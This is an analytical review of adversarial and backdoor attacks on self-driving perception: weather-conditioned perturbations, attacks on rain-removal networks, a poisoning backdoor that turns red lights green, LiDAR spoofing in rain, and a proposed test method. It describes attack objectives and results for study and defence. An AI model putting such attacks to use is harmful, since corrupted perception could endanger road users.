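*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses fluorescent ink and an invisible ultraviolet lamp, and the model reads the sign correctly until the lamp comes on. This attack is a backdoor, however, because the attacker has trained the model to make the mistake. In the paper's scenario, the attacker controls the training and then publishes the model on a public platform for others to download.

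The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

λ · (loss on ordinary images) + (1 − λ) · (loss on images with the trigger and a false label)

This resembles the two-part objectives for exclusive perturbations, but the attacker adjusts the model's weights instead of the pattern. The pattern can therefore be almost anything, and Yuan and colleagues chose one that resembles common graffiti. In *ITPATCH*, the attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has.

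Selective backdoors are no evidence that a perturbation could be equally selective against an unaltered model. The attacker trains a backdoored model to distinguish the two conditions, whereas a perturbation has to rely on the optics or on differences in how the model already responds.

If a tester finds a pattern that causes errors only under a certain light, trying it on an independently trained model may help show whether it triggers a backdoor or is an ordinary adversarial pattern. If the second model also makes an error, a backdoor is less likely. A normal result would be less conclusive, because adversarial patterns also often fail to transfer between models.

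## Are there perturbations that work only in rain, snow or fog?

Nobody appears to have published a perturbation that works in rain, snow or fog and does little in clear weather. The closest is an attack on a network that removes rain from camera images, but the researchers did not test the attack on dry scenes.

Most research that combines weather with adversarial attacks uses the weather itself as the attack. The researcher adds artificial rain, snow or fog to an image, and this misleads the model. For contextual scope, weather must instead be the condition in which a separate perturbation works. For example, rain is already falling in the scene, and the attacker adds a fixed change that need not look like rain.

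### Fake weather as the attack

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) describes three masks of pale pixels that imitate rain, snow and hail on a camera lens. The team designed the masks by hand after studying photographs of real weather, so the attacker needs to know only the size of the image. Each mask is applied unchanged to every image. The team tested the masks on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs with three classifiers. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong.

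| Classifier | No mask | Rain | Snow | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| CapsNet | 20.2 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 63.0 |

The paper reports the last three columns as success rates of 30% to 82.5%. Subtracting the errors in the first column leaves 10 to 72 percentage points. Even this remaining effect may have little to do with the resemblance to weather. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and the snow mask covers about 150 of their 1,024 pixels. A random scatter of pale dots might therefore do as much damage, but Marchisio and colleagues did not test one.

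Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, attacked models that predict a steering angle from a road image. They trained a second network, the generator, to turn sunny road images into foggy ones, and added a term to its loss that rewards fog that changes the steering:

minimise θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|

Here N is the steering model, φ(x) is the foggy version of image x, and θ is the smallest change the attacker wants, set at 0.5 radians (about 29°). The generator computes a different fog pattern for each image. Compared with fog from a generator trained without this term, the misleading fog changed the predicted angle by an average of 1.09 radians on one steering model and 0.76 on another. Training the first model on such fog cut the average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians.

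*Distracting Downpour*, by Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, simulates the most realistic weather. It attacks optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. The method places simulated particles in the three-dimensional scene, so a snowflake can pass behind an object and falls consistently from one frame to the next. It then adjusts the particles' positions, colours and transparency separately for each pair of frames.

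Unlike *fakeWeather*, this study includes a control with randomly placed particles. Adding 3,000 of them changed the estimated motion by an average of 2.56 to 10.68 pixels, depending on the network. Optimising the particles raised the change to between 5.71 and 16.01 pixels, so random particles alone accounted for 40% to 72% of the final effect. Schmalfuss and colleagues use the method to find out how badly a network could perform in plausible weather. They do not present it as a threat on the road, since nobody can control how snowflakes move.

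Other studies have tried to make such attacks more realistic. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) imitated its computed rain with a watering can and an electric fan, and acknowledged the possible objection that natural rain cannot be controlled. In *AdvRain* (2023), Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique searched for raindrop positions that fool a classifier on all objects of one class. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) used optimised fog against classifiers of aerial and satellite images. The fog transferred well between networks, apparently because it shifted their internal responses in similar directions.

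None of this is evidence for contextual scope, because the three main studies added fake weather to ordinary photographs, sunny roads and frames from an animated film. In the notation of the scope measure, the fake rain is δ and the set S consists mostly of scenes without rain. If these attacks have a weather context at all, it is closer to clear weather.

### One shift for every rainy image

Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Auto-driving Threat*, came closer to a perturbation that works only in rain by attacking rain removal, a cleaning step that some researchers propose to run before detection. A rain-removal network models the camera image as a clean background plus a layer of streaks and drops, and estimates the background. If it fails, the detector receives a poor image.

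The universal rain-removal attack moves pixels by small distances without adding anything to the image. The movements follow a field, a map that gives each position one horizontal and one vertical shift. Where a shift ends between pixels, the computer blends the neighbouring values. For example, a point a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 0.40 to one of value 0.80 gets the value 0.50. If both neighbours have the value 0.40, the shift changes nothing. The field therefore alters edges but leaves flat areas, such as an overcast sky, almost unchanged.

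The field is identical for every image, so it meets the requirement that a contextual perturbation be fixed and image-agnostic. It doesn't fit the formula x + δ, because the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. The objective needs only a small adjustment. Let T(x) be the shifted image, G the rain-removal network and B the clear photograph of the same scene. The attack looks for the field that gives the lowest value of

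SSIM( G(T(x)), G(x) ) + φ · SSIM( G(T(x)), B )

averaged over the rainy training images. SSIM, or structural similarity, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The first term makes the cleaned image differ from what the network would normally produce, the second makes it differ from the real scene, and φ (here a number, not the fog generator) sets the balance.

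The team used RainDS, a dataset that includes real photographs of rainy scenes, and a rain-removal network called RainCCN. They compared the optimised field with random shifts, then ran the object detector YOLOv5 and a commercial scene-recognition service from Tencent on the cleaned images. Identification error measures how much a system's labels for the cleaned image differ from its labels for the clear photograph.

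| Measure on the cleaned image | No attack | Random shift | Optimised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the clear image (SSIM) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Identification error, YOLOv5 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Identification error, Tencent | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Hu and colleagues summarise the first row as a 39.5% loss of similarity. Similarity fell by 0.32 in total, and the random shift caused 0.14 of that. Optimisation caused more than half of the damage to the picture, but it contributed much less to the errors that matter for driving. YOLOv5's error rose by 0.04 under attack, and the random shift accounts for 0.03 of that. The figures are rounded to two decimals, so the remaining 0.01 is barely distinguishable from zero.

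The similarity figures may mislead for two further reasons. The paper does not give the size of the random shifts, which may have been weaker than the optimised ones. If so, the comparison would overstate the benefit of optimisation. Moving pixels also lowers SSIM by itself. Even if RainCCN removed every drop perfectly, the result would match the clear photograph less well because the attack had moved its pixels. Applying the same field to the clear photograph and measuring its SSIM against the original would show how much of the decrease is unrelated to rain removal.

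### How a rain remover could confine an attack to rain

The attack is still interesting because of where it acts. Suppose a car runs the rain remover G only when it rains, and passes the image straight to its detector D at other times. The output is then

D(G(x)) in rain, and D(x) in dry weather.

A shift that disrupts G but barely affects D would cause errors in rain but not in dry weather. Neither network would have to respond differently to different weather, because the car's software would switch a component on or off depending on the conditions. An attacker could get an exclusive perturbation this way without having to balance two losses, a difficult step that class-specific attacks require.

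For the perturbation to work only in rain, the car would need a rain remover that switches off in dry weather. Hu and colleagues describe rain removal as a key preparatory step for perception, but they do not name a production car that uses it. If the remover ran all the time, it would also process perturbed dry images and might spoil them too. The detector would also have to tolerate the shift when it received the image directly.

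Hu and colleagues did not test whether the attack is harmless in dry scenes. RainDS includes clear photographs of the rainy scenes, so they could easily have applied the same field to both versions and compared the detector's errors, with the streets and objects held constant. The study also covered only one rain-removal model and included no real-world attack.

Even if a test succeeded, the attack would work whenever the rain remover was on, whatever the weather. A rain sensor might react to spray from a lorry on a dry day, and fail to react to a wet road after a shower.

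This problem could arise without an attacker. Hu and colleagues suggest that their fixed field could also represent a degraded sensor, since a flaw in the optics distorts every image in the same way. If such a flaw affected a rain remover but not the detector, a car could pass all its dry-weather checks and then perform badly in heavy rain.

### Other attacks on the cleaning step

Yu, Yang and colleagues had already attacked six rain-removal networks in *Towards Robust Rain Removal Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), although Hu and colleagues believed they were the first to raise this threat. The 2022 paper used the projected gradient attack to compute a new perturbation for each image, so the scope is individual. Its results are nevertheless better evidence that the rain-removal component is a weak point. The images were Cityscapes street scenes with synthetic rain, and the attack aimed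 only to degrade the cleaned image, without using the segmentation or detection model that would process it.

Segmentation still collapsed at a budget of only 2/255. Averaged over four budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, the mean IoU was between 0.10 and 0.39, depending on the rain remover and the type of attack. Pedestrian detection held up better, with an average precision of 0.45 to 0.72. This fits the small effect on YOLOv5 in the later study, and suggests that a rain-only attack through the rain-removal step would disrupt a car's mapping of the drivable road more than its detection of pedestrians.

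Yu and colleagues also point out that rain streaks hide a perturbation, so they tried an attack that changes only the parts of the image with rain in them. An attacker may therefore be able to use a larger perturbation budget in rain than in sunshine without being noticed, and a perturbation could be stronger in rain for that reason alone. To separate this from any other effect of rain, a researcher would have to compare rainy and dry images at the same budget. Foggy images can go through a similar cleaning step, and *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (2023) attacks the networks that perform it.

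An attacker who can tamper with training can target rainy conditions more easily. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues altered 6.25% of the image pairs used to train a network that removes raindrops from images. In each altered pair, the traffic light was red in the rainy image and green in the clean one. The trained network turned red lights green while removing raindrops almost as well as before (SSIM fell by 0.13%).

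In one version of Ding and colleagues' backdoor, the cleaning network changes any red light, and in another it does so only when a certain cartoon picture appears with the light. Rain is relevant only because a car would use the network in rain, so the survey *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) is not quite right to describe the backdoor as triggered by special weather such as rain. Like other backdoors, it is not evidence about networks trained without tampering, but it does show how much harm a corrupted cleaning step could cause.

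### Rain as cover for a LiDAR attack

Rain can also help an attack that doesn't depend on it. In *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues studied attackers who send false laser returns to a car's LiDAR to make it detect another car that isn't there. The attack changes a cloud of distance measurements rather than an image, but the team compared clear weather with three levels of rain, which camera studies seldom do.

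In simulation, 20 or fewer false points were usually enough for the attack to succeed, and it did not need rain. By the looser of the paper's two success criteria, it worked in every clear-weather trial, at all distances from 10 to 24 m and with both LiDAR models. Heavy rain did not change this at short range, but it cut the success rate to 20% for the lower-resolution LiDAR at 20 to 24 m.

Rain weakens some defences, which look for the gap, or shadow, that a solid object leaves in the laser returns from the road behind it. A film of water reflects the laser away from the sensor, so the returns from a wet road are full of gaps and a false car no longer stands out. In the team's earlier wet-road experiments, these defences failed at distances of about 10 m or more, however hard it was raining. Whether the car notices the attack therefore depends on whether the road is wet. The simulation did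 not include wet roads, so Capraru and colleagues have not measured both effects in one experiment.

### The missing comparison

The direct test would be to optimise a fixed perturbation on rainy, snowy or foggy driving images and then measure its effect on clear ones. Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026, three of them limited to 2024–2026, found no such study. They could have missed work published only in journals or at conferences, and would not have found car makers' unpublished tests.

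Several recent studies address related questions. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) optimised patterns in a simulator at clear noon, then tested them in rain, under cloud and at sunset. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against roadside pedestrian detectors in five conditions and found the same peak success rate, 79.17%, in foggy rain and on a clear night, which suggests that the cause is poor visibility rather than rain. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combined an altered stop sign with severe fog and low light in simulation, but altering one sign is not an image-agnostic perturbation.

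*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tests them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A test for perturbations that work only in bad weather would need this kind of baseline for the mistakes that weather causes on its own.

Like *SwitchPatch*, *TPatch* (2024) describes a patch that stays harmless until a trigger appears. The trigger is a signal that distorts the camera's image in a chosen way, and the designers trained the patch to work under that distortion but not under natural ones.

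A first attempt to make a perturbation that works only in certain weather could use existing weather simulations. During training, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* gives each image one of seven treatments at random, including snow, rain, fog and no change. But the simulated snow mainly brightens dark pixels, so a patch that worked only in this snow might depend on brightness and fail on a real snowy road.

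## What happens when existing attacks are tried in other weather and from other angles?

Most attacks on driving perception don't target a particular weather condition or viewing angle, but their strength varies with both. A change of viewpoint usually weakens them. Darkness and fog often make them look stronger, though much of the apparent increase comes from poor visibility. At night, for example, even a random pattern can hide a car from a detector.

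### A hundred simulated attacks

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for testing attacks under many conditions. It has nine weather settings: clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. It also has five camera setups: fixed in front of the object, fixed looking down on it, flying over it, circling it at roughly 5–10 m, and circling it at 20–30 m.

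With ten objects, four attack algorithms and three detectors, there are 5,400 possible configurations. The team ran 100 of them, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling so that each weather setting, camera path and so on appeared about equally often. For each configuration, they optimised a new texture for the object's surface. They counted the attack as successful if the detector's mAP fell below 0.5.

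The team excluded 14 configurations in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the remaining 86 (46.5%). To find out which factors mattered, the team fitted a statistical model to these results and measured how much worse it fitted when they removed each factor. The p-value is the probability that the fit would worsen at least as much as it did if the factor had no effect.

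| Factor | Contribution to the model's fit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 22% | 0.002 |
| Camera path | 10% | 0.020 |
| Weather | 4% | 0.84 |
| Attack algorithm | 2% | 0.51 |
| Detector | under 1% | 0.75 |

The attacks succeeded on all 8 traffic lights and 8 of 10 buses, but only 1 of 10 pedestrians. Success rates varied by camera path, from 78% with the fixed elevated camera to 20% with the flyover.

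### Why weather seemed not to matter

The team optimised and tested each texture in the same weather, so a texture made for heavy fog only had to work in heavy fog. The experiment therefore tests whether an attacker who knows the weather in advance can find a texture that works in it. It provides no evidence about whether a texture made for noon would work in fog.

This experiment optimised a texture for each of nine weather settings and tested each texture only in its own setting. We therefore can't tell from the results whether each texture works only in that weather or in all nine settings. Finding out would require testing each texture in the other eight settings, which makes 72 more combinations.

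Even the success rates on the diagonal are uncertain, because each weather setting has only about ten configurations, which gives each rate a margin of error of some 30 percentage points. The paper describes the rates as the same in all nine settings, but a p-value of 0.84 shows only that the test found no clear difference. Excluding objects that the detector could not find also removed the cases where weather did the most harm.

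It is also unclear how closely each texture was fitted to its weather. The supplement describes computing the detector's loss on images from Mitsuba, a rendering program that provides the gradients, but the paper notes that Mitsuba does not support complex weather.

A laboratory study has a similar limitation. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, projected a pattern onto a model car 33 cm long and improved the pattern using a camera's view of the result. They tried every combination of three projectors, three levels of room light, three distances and three angles, 81 runs in all. The table gives the median fall in the detector's confidence.

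| Factor | Settings | Median fall in confidence (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room light | 100, 200, 400 lux | 12.7, 10.6, 8.9 | 0.33 |
| Distance | 0.5, 1, 1.5 m | 0.7, 15.9, 76.5 | below 0.001 |
| Angle | 0°, −20°, 20° | 45.5, 10.5, 6.3 | 0.11 |
| Projector output | 1,800, 3,000, 6,000 lumens | 6.7, 9.2, 29.6 | 0.09 |

Biton and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to changes in lighting, but they learned a new pattern in each setting, and 400 lux is still only indoor light. The effect of distance is also hard to judge. Beyond 1.5 m, the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so it was probably already close to failing at 1.5 m.

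### One texture in nine kinds of weather

A second experiment in *ALLUDE* does test transfer between weathers. The team applied three published car camouflage textures, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, unchanged to the same car model in all nine weather settings. The detector was DETR, a transformer-based model that none of the three had been made to attack. The team also tested ordinary paint, a random texture, and their own texture, optimised against DETR at clear noon. The table gives the car's mAP.

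| Weather | Ordinary paint | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | Team's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
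| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The paper's main text says the camera was in front of the car, but the caption to these results says it was the fixed elevated camera. The numbers fit the caption, since the clear-noon results differ from those the paper lists separately for the frontal camera. FCA, for example, has 1.00 in these results and 0.53 in the frontal ones.

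CAMOU hides the car at dusk, at night and in heavy rain, but has no effect at noon or in fog. This pattern is not evidence that CAMOU was designed as a contextual attack, because the random texture produces almost the same results. The two never differ by more than 0.10 except in heavy fog, where the random texture hides the car and CAMOU does not.

The scoring takes DETR's own detections of the ordinary car as the correct answer, so the car's score of 1.00 at night does not show how confident those detections were. DETR may have barely detected the car in the dark, in which case almost any strange texture could have hidden it.

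FCA's results in fog are harder to dismiss, because it reduced mAP to 0.06 in light fog and 0.00 in medium fog, while the random texture left it at 1.00 in both. FCA had no effect at clear noon from the same camera, so the combination of this texture and fog seems to matter. Of all these tests, this one comes closest to showing a fixed pattern that works in fog but not in clear weather, though the pattern apparently wasn't designed to do so. However, FCA also hid the car at dusk and at night, and had some effect at noon from the front.

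The evidence is also limited to one car model and one random texture. Each weather result comes from 48 frames taken by a stationary camera, so the frames are nearly identical. A small drop in the detector's confidence could therefore put the detection below the reporting threshold in every frame and change the result from 1.00 to 0.00.

RAUCA and the team's own texture hid the car in every setting, including clear noon, where the random texture had no effect. Changing the weather weakened neither of them, and CAMOU and FCA already had no effect at noon, although the paper's abstract says that testing under diverse weather and camera paths weakened every attack. RAUCA was designed with varied weather in mind, as Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. This was evidently not essential, since the team's own texture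 was optimised only at clear noon and still worked in all nine settings. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, adding simulated weather during optimisation did not necessarily strengthen the patch either.

### Pedestrians in darkness and fog

*AdvSerial* describes clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. The weather tests used *PADetBench*, a simulated test environment by Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) that keeps the scene, camera and lighting the same for every attack. Lian and colleagues compared 23 attacks on 48 detectors and found that physical conditions easily changed the results. The attacks also did worse than in their original papers, which the team attributes to newer detectors and a stricter range of conditions.

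The *AdvSerial* tests covered five patterns, each made against a different detector, with the camera pointed down at 60° from 8 to 12 m away. The table averages the results for the five patterns. The last column gives the share of otherwise detected pedestrians that the pattern hides, assuming the detector still misses those it would miss without the pattern.

| Weather | Missed without pattern (%) | Missed with pattern (%) | Difference (points) | Share hidden (%) |
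|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6 | 36.8 | 31.3 | 33 |
| Heavy rain | 6.9 | 32.5 | 25.6 | 27 |
| Clear night | 30.6 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 57 |
| Fog | 26.4 | 67.5 | 41.1 | 56 |
| Fog and rain | 13.9 | 65.2 | 51.3 | 60 |

The raw success rate is 33 points higher at night than on a sunny day, but 25 of those points come from pedestrians the detector would have missed without the attack. When such misses are excluded, the largest increase over a sunny day is 20 points, in fog and rain combined. Rain alone slightly weakens the attack.

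The effect of visibility looks larger in the last column. At night and in fog, the patterns hid more than half of the pedestrians that the detector would otherwise have found, compared with a third in sunshine. These results are compatible, because poor visibility can hide some people and make others easier to hide. But the weather comparison did not include a random pattern, so it cannot show how much of the remaining increase depends on optimisation. *AdvSerial* attributes the link with weather to the features that the patterns suppress, but the CAMOU results show that a random texture can show a similar link.

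### Moving the camera

Viewpoint had a clearer effect than weather in *ALLUDE*. The team's own texture hid the car from the elevated camera in all weather but mostly failed from other viewpoints.

| Camera path at clear noon | Ordinary paint | Random | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | Team's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
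| Close circle | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide circle | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

On the three moving paths, the team's own texture did no better than the random one. Only RAUCA beat the random texture on every path. The same group's earlier work on a system called UNDREAM may explain the team's result. In *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) found that optimisation significantly changes only the parts of a texture that the camera can see, so a texture made from one fixed position may be little more than its starting pattern on the far side of the car.

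Kong and colleagues studied how distance and angle affect an attack on Dolphins, a driving model that answers questions about camera images. Their camouflage for a simulated car succeeded 78% of the time at 5 m and 56% at 10 m, where its texture covers fewer pixels. The paper gives the same two percentages as its overall success rates for planning and prediction, so it is unclear which task the distance results apply to.

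The camouflage also worked less well as the camera moved from steep downward angles towards a level view. It was weakest at the shallowest angle, 22.5°, even though the team had sampled that angle three times as often as the others during training. This matters on the road because a car's camera normally sees other vehicles from an even shallower angle. The team did not test the camouflage in different weather.

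By the paper's main measure, a random texture used as a control never caused an error, while the camouflage caused errors 54% of the time on average across three driving tasks. But the random texture did change the model's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, similarity to the original answers fell to 0.60 with the random texture and 0.41 with the camouflage, so the drop from the random texture was about two-thirds as large.

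A steeper view can make an attack less effective. In a separate *AdvSerial* test, the clothing pattern succeeded almost every time at downward angles up to 60°, but only about 57% of the time between 80° and 90°, where the wearer's head and upper body partly covered it. Some patterns that repeat across the whole garment still worked more than 75% of the time at those steepest angles.

### Attack, visibility or simulator?

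Comparisons with photographs of real objects show how much the simulation method matters. *AdvScene* compares photographs of printed patches on signs and household objects with images simulated in two ways from the same camera positions. One method pastes a flat, distorted patch onto the picture, and the other attaches the patch to a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. The table gives the attack success rate for five of the eight combinations of distance and angle.

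| Distance and angle | Real photographs (%) | Pasted patch (%) | Reconstructed scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m, 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |

The pasted patch appeared to work 60% of the time when seen close up and from the side, while the real patch almost never worked under those conditions. The reconstruction avoided that error but overestimated success beyond 3 m by 15 to 17 percentage points. Its overall success rate was within one percentage point of the real patch's, partly because errors in different conditions cancelled out. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still misrepresent how an attack's success depends on distance.

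*AdvSerial* shows a similar gap between simulators. At a downward angle of about 60°, the pattern worked nearly every time in its own rendered scenes, but the five patterns worked only 29% to 46% of the time on a sunny day in *PADetBench*. The tests may have differed in other ways, but this gap is larger than any difference between weathers in the *PADetBench* results.

Simulated weather can also change several conditions at once. In *ALLUDE*, heavier rain means more drops, more fog and dimmer light. The random texture hid the car at dusk but had no effect in light or medium fog. Its growing effect in heavier rain may therefore come from the dimmer light, though the drops could also contribute.

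The clearest effects of optimisation came from RAUCA and the team's own texture at clear noon, when visibility was good and the random texture had no effect. Poor visibility is the most likely explanation for CAMOU's apparently stronger results in darkness and rain, and for most of the increase in *AdvSerial*'s raw success rate at night. The loss of strength from new viewpoints is at least partly real, since it also appears in photographs, but its size depends heavily on the simulator. The random texture's results make it unlikely that visibility alone explains FCA's effect in fog, but without tests in real fog, the effect could still come from how the simulator draws fog.

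## How would a driving system be tested for weaknesses confined to one condition?

To find a weakness confined to one driving condition, a tester has to compute a perturbation for each condition and then test it in all the others. Nobody appears to have done this for weather. A standard for describing driving conditions, datasets sorted by weather and ordinary statistics provide most of what is needed, but the method below for combining them is a proposal.

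| Step | What already exists | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the contexts | A standard way to describe where and when a system can drive | Using it to decide what an attacker might target |
| Collect matched scenes | Datasets that show one place in several conditions | Relying on matched scenes to show that weather is the cause |
| Divide the images by place and drive | A geographic split in one real dataset | Applying it to the images used to compute perturbations |
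| Compute one perturbation per context, and a universal one | Universal and class-specific attacks | Selecting by weather |
| Test each one in every context | Random control patterns | The full matrix, with controls in each context |
| Search combinations of conditions | Sampling in simulators | Confirming weak combinations on new images |

### Choosing the contexts

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions in which its developer designed it to work. *Road Vehicles* (2023), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for describing an ODD (ISO 34503), sorts these conditions into scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions; and dynamic elements, such as traffic. It lists rainfall, snowfall, particulates and illumination separately under environmental conditions. The road surface comes under scenery, so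 a tester can treat falling rain and wet ground as separate contexts.

Under the standard, limits should be measurable. One of its examples is a system that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour. If a developer writes only "rainfall", that includes every intensity, so the tester has to include downpours.

If a system's operational design domain (ODD) covers clear weather, rain and snow, the simplest choice is to treat each as one context and to tolerate variation in light, distance and angle within it. ISO also calls for tests across the boundary of the ODD and outside it, where the correct response may be not to start. A tester who tries a system designed only for light rain in heavy rain would therefore record whether it started, as well as what it failed to detect.

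Developers must compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the scenarios cover. But the standard doesn't set basic test procedures, so the tester chooses the number of trials and which attacks to use.

Weather may also be the wrong way to group images. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a person detector on photographs with 17 kinds of artificial damage, from families including weather, blur and noise. Family was a poor predictor of which kinds of damage affected the detector similarly. Snow might therefore affect a detector more like blur does than like rain does. A tester who finds a weakness that appears in snow should try the same perturbation on blurred or low-contrast images from clear days.

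### What the datasets contain

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is the largest real collection of the four compared here. It contains 100,000 videos of 40 seconds each, gathered from drivers in the United States. One frame from each video is tagged with the weather and time of day. Becker and colleagues count 2,862 snowy daytime images in the training set and 422 in the validation set. For rain, the numbers are 2,522 and 396. Daytime fog is rare, with 48 images in the training set and 5 in the validation set.

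The tags need checking. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that some images tagged "rainy" show clear or cloudy weather, and describes picking out the truly rainy ones by hand. *Additional BDD100K Context Annotations* (Heidecker, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) adds 11 attributes to about 80,000 of the images, including precipitation, reflections and whether the windscreen is clear. These would help to separate rain in the air from drops on the glass.

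*ACDC* (2021) is smaller but better suited to comparing weather conditions. It has 4,006 images divided about equally between fog, night, rain and snow, each paired with an image of the same place in normal conditions. Only 1,503 of the normal images have detailed labels. For the others, a tester could compare the model's output with and without the perturbation, as when calculating the fooling rate. The camera was mounted differently for the clear-weather drives than for those in fog, rain and snow, which might complicate comparisons between conditions.

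Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce *SHIFT*, a dataset with 4,250 sequences in fixed conditions and 600 in which the conditions change gradually. The conditions include six times of day, several levels of cloud, three of rain and two of fog, but no snow. Each fixed sequence starts from a random state, so the clear and rainy ones show different scenes. The "heavy rain" setting also maximizes cloud cover and water on the ground and adds a little fog, so an attack that works there doesn't necessarily depend on falling rain. The gradual sequences could show whether an attack weakens gradually or stops suddenly as rain sets in. SysCV's *SHIFT Dataset DevKit* (2022) lets researchers download the gradual sequences separately, for research use.

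*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) also used CARLA, but it repeated the same 666 scenes in clear air and in three densities of fog, with the same vehicles in the same positions. The labels cover cars and other four-wheeled vehicles but not pedestrians.

| Dataset | Source | Weather other than clear | Same scene in clear weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | Real | Cloud, rain, snow, very little fog | No |
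| *ACDC* | Real | Fog, rain, snow | Yes, from another drive |
| *SHIFT* | Simulated | Cloud, rain, fog | No |
| *FogDrive* | Simulated | Three densities of fog | Yes, identical |

None of the four shows the same scene with and without snow. A tester could try to generate such images from real recordings. *WeatherCity* (2026) reconstructs a city scene and renders it again in different weather, but someone has to tune the weather particles by hand. *RealWeather* (2026) changes the weather in a driving video to match a written description, but without fine control over where the effects appear.

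Generating images introduces errors of its own. For *SparseWAM* (2026), researchers used an image editor to turn 400 daytime frames into night scenes and 400 into rainy ones, instructing it to keep the layout and all objects unchanged. They warn that such editing can silently alter other road users or the road itself. If the editor erases a pedestrian, the tester will record a miss that neither the weather nor the attack caused. Testers also need to check the severity of generated effects. In work by Becker and colleagues, a standard snow effect failed a check that images should look less like the original as the effect gets stronger.

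### Snow, or the place where it fell?

Real weather also changes the lighting, traffic and scenery, and testers can't control its strength, as Panwar and colleagues point out for fog. As a result, an attack can seem specific to one kind of weather when it isn't.

Suppose a perturbation hides 60% of pedestrians in villages and 5% in cities, whatever the weather. In the dataset, 90% of the snowy images come from villages, but only 10% of the clear ones do.

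| Images | Share from villages | Pedestrians hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy | 90% | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5% |
| Clear | 10% | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5% |

The perturbation appears to have a selectivity of 44 percentage points for snow, although snow has no effect on it. If half the images in each weather condition came from villages, the perturbation would hide 32.5% of pedestrians in both conditions, and its selectivity would be zero.

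*ACDC* includes a second recording of each route in clear weather, with the images matched by GPS position, so the buildings are the same but the traffic and parked cars differ. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) instead covers every condition on every route, on a small scale. It has four routes (campus, motorway, residential and rural), each recorded in fog, rain, snow and three kinds of light. A tester could check whether a snow-only effect appears on all four. Only the campus route was also recorded in "sufficient light", so the others lack that baseline.

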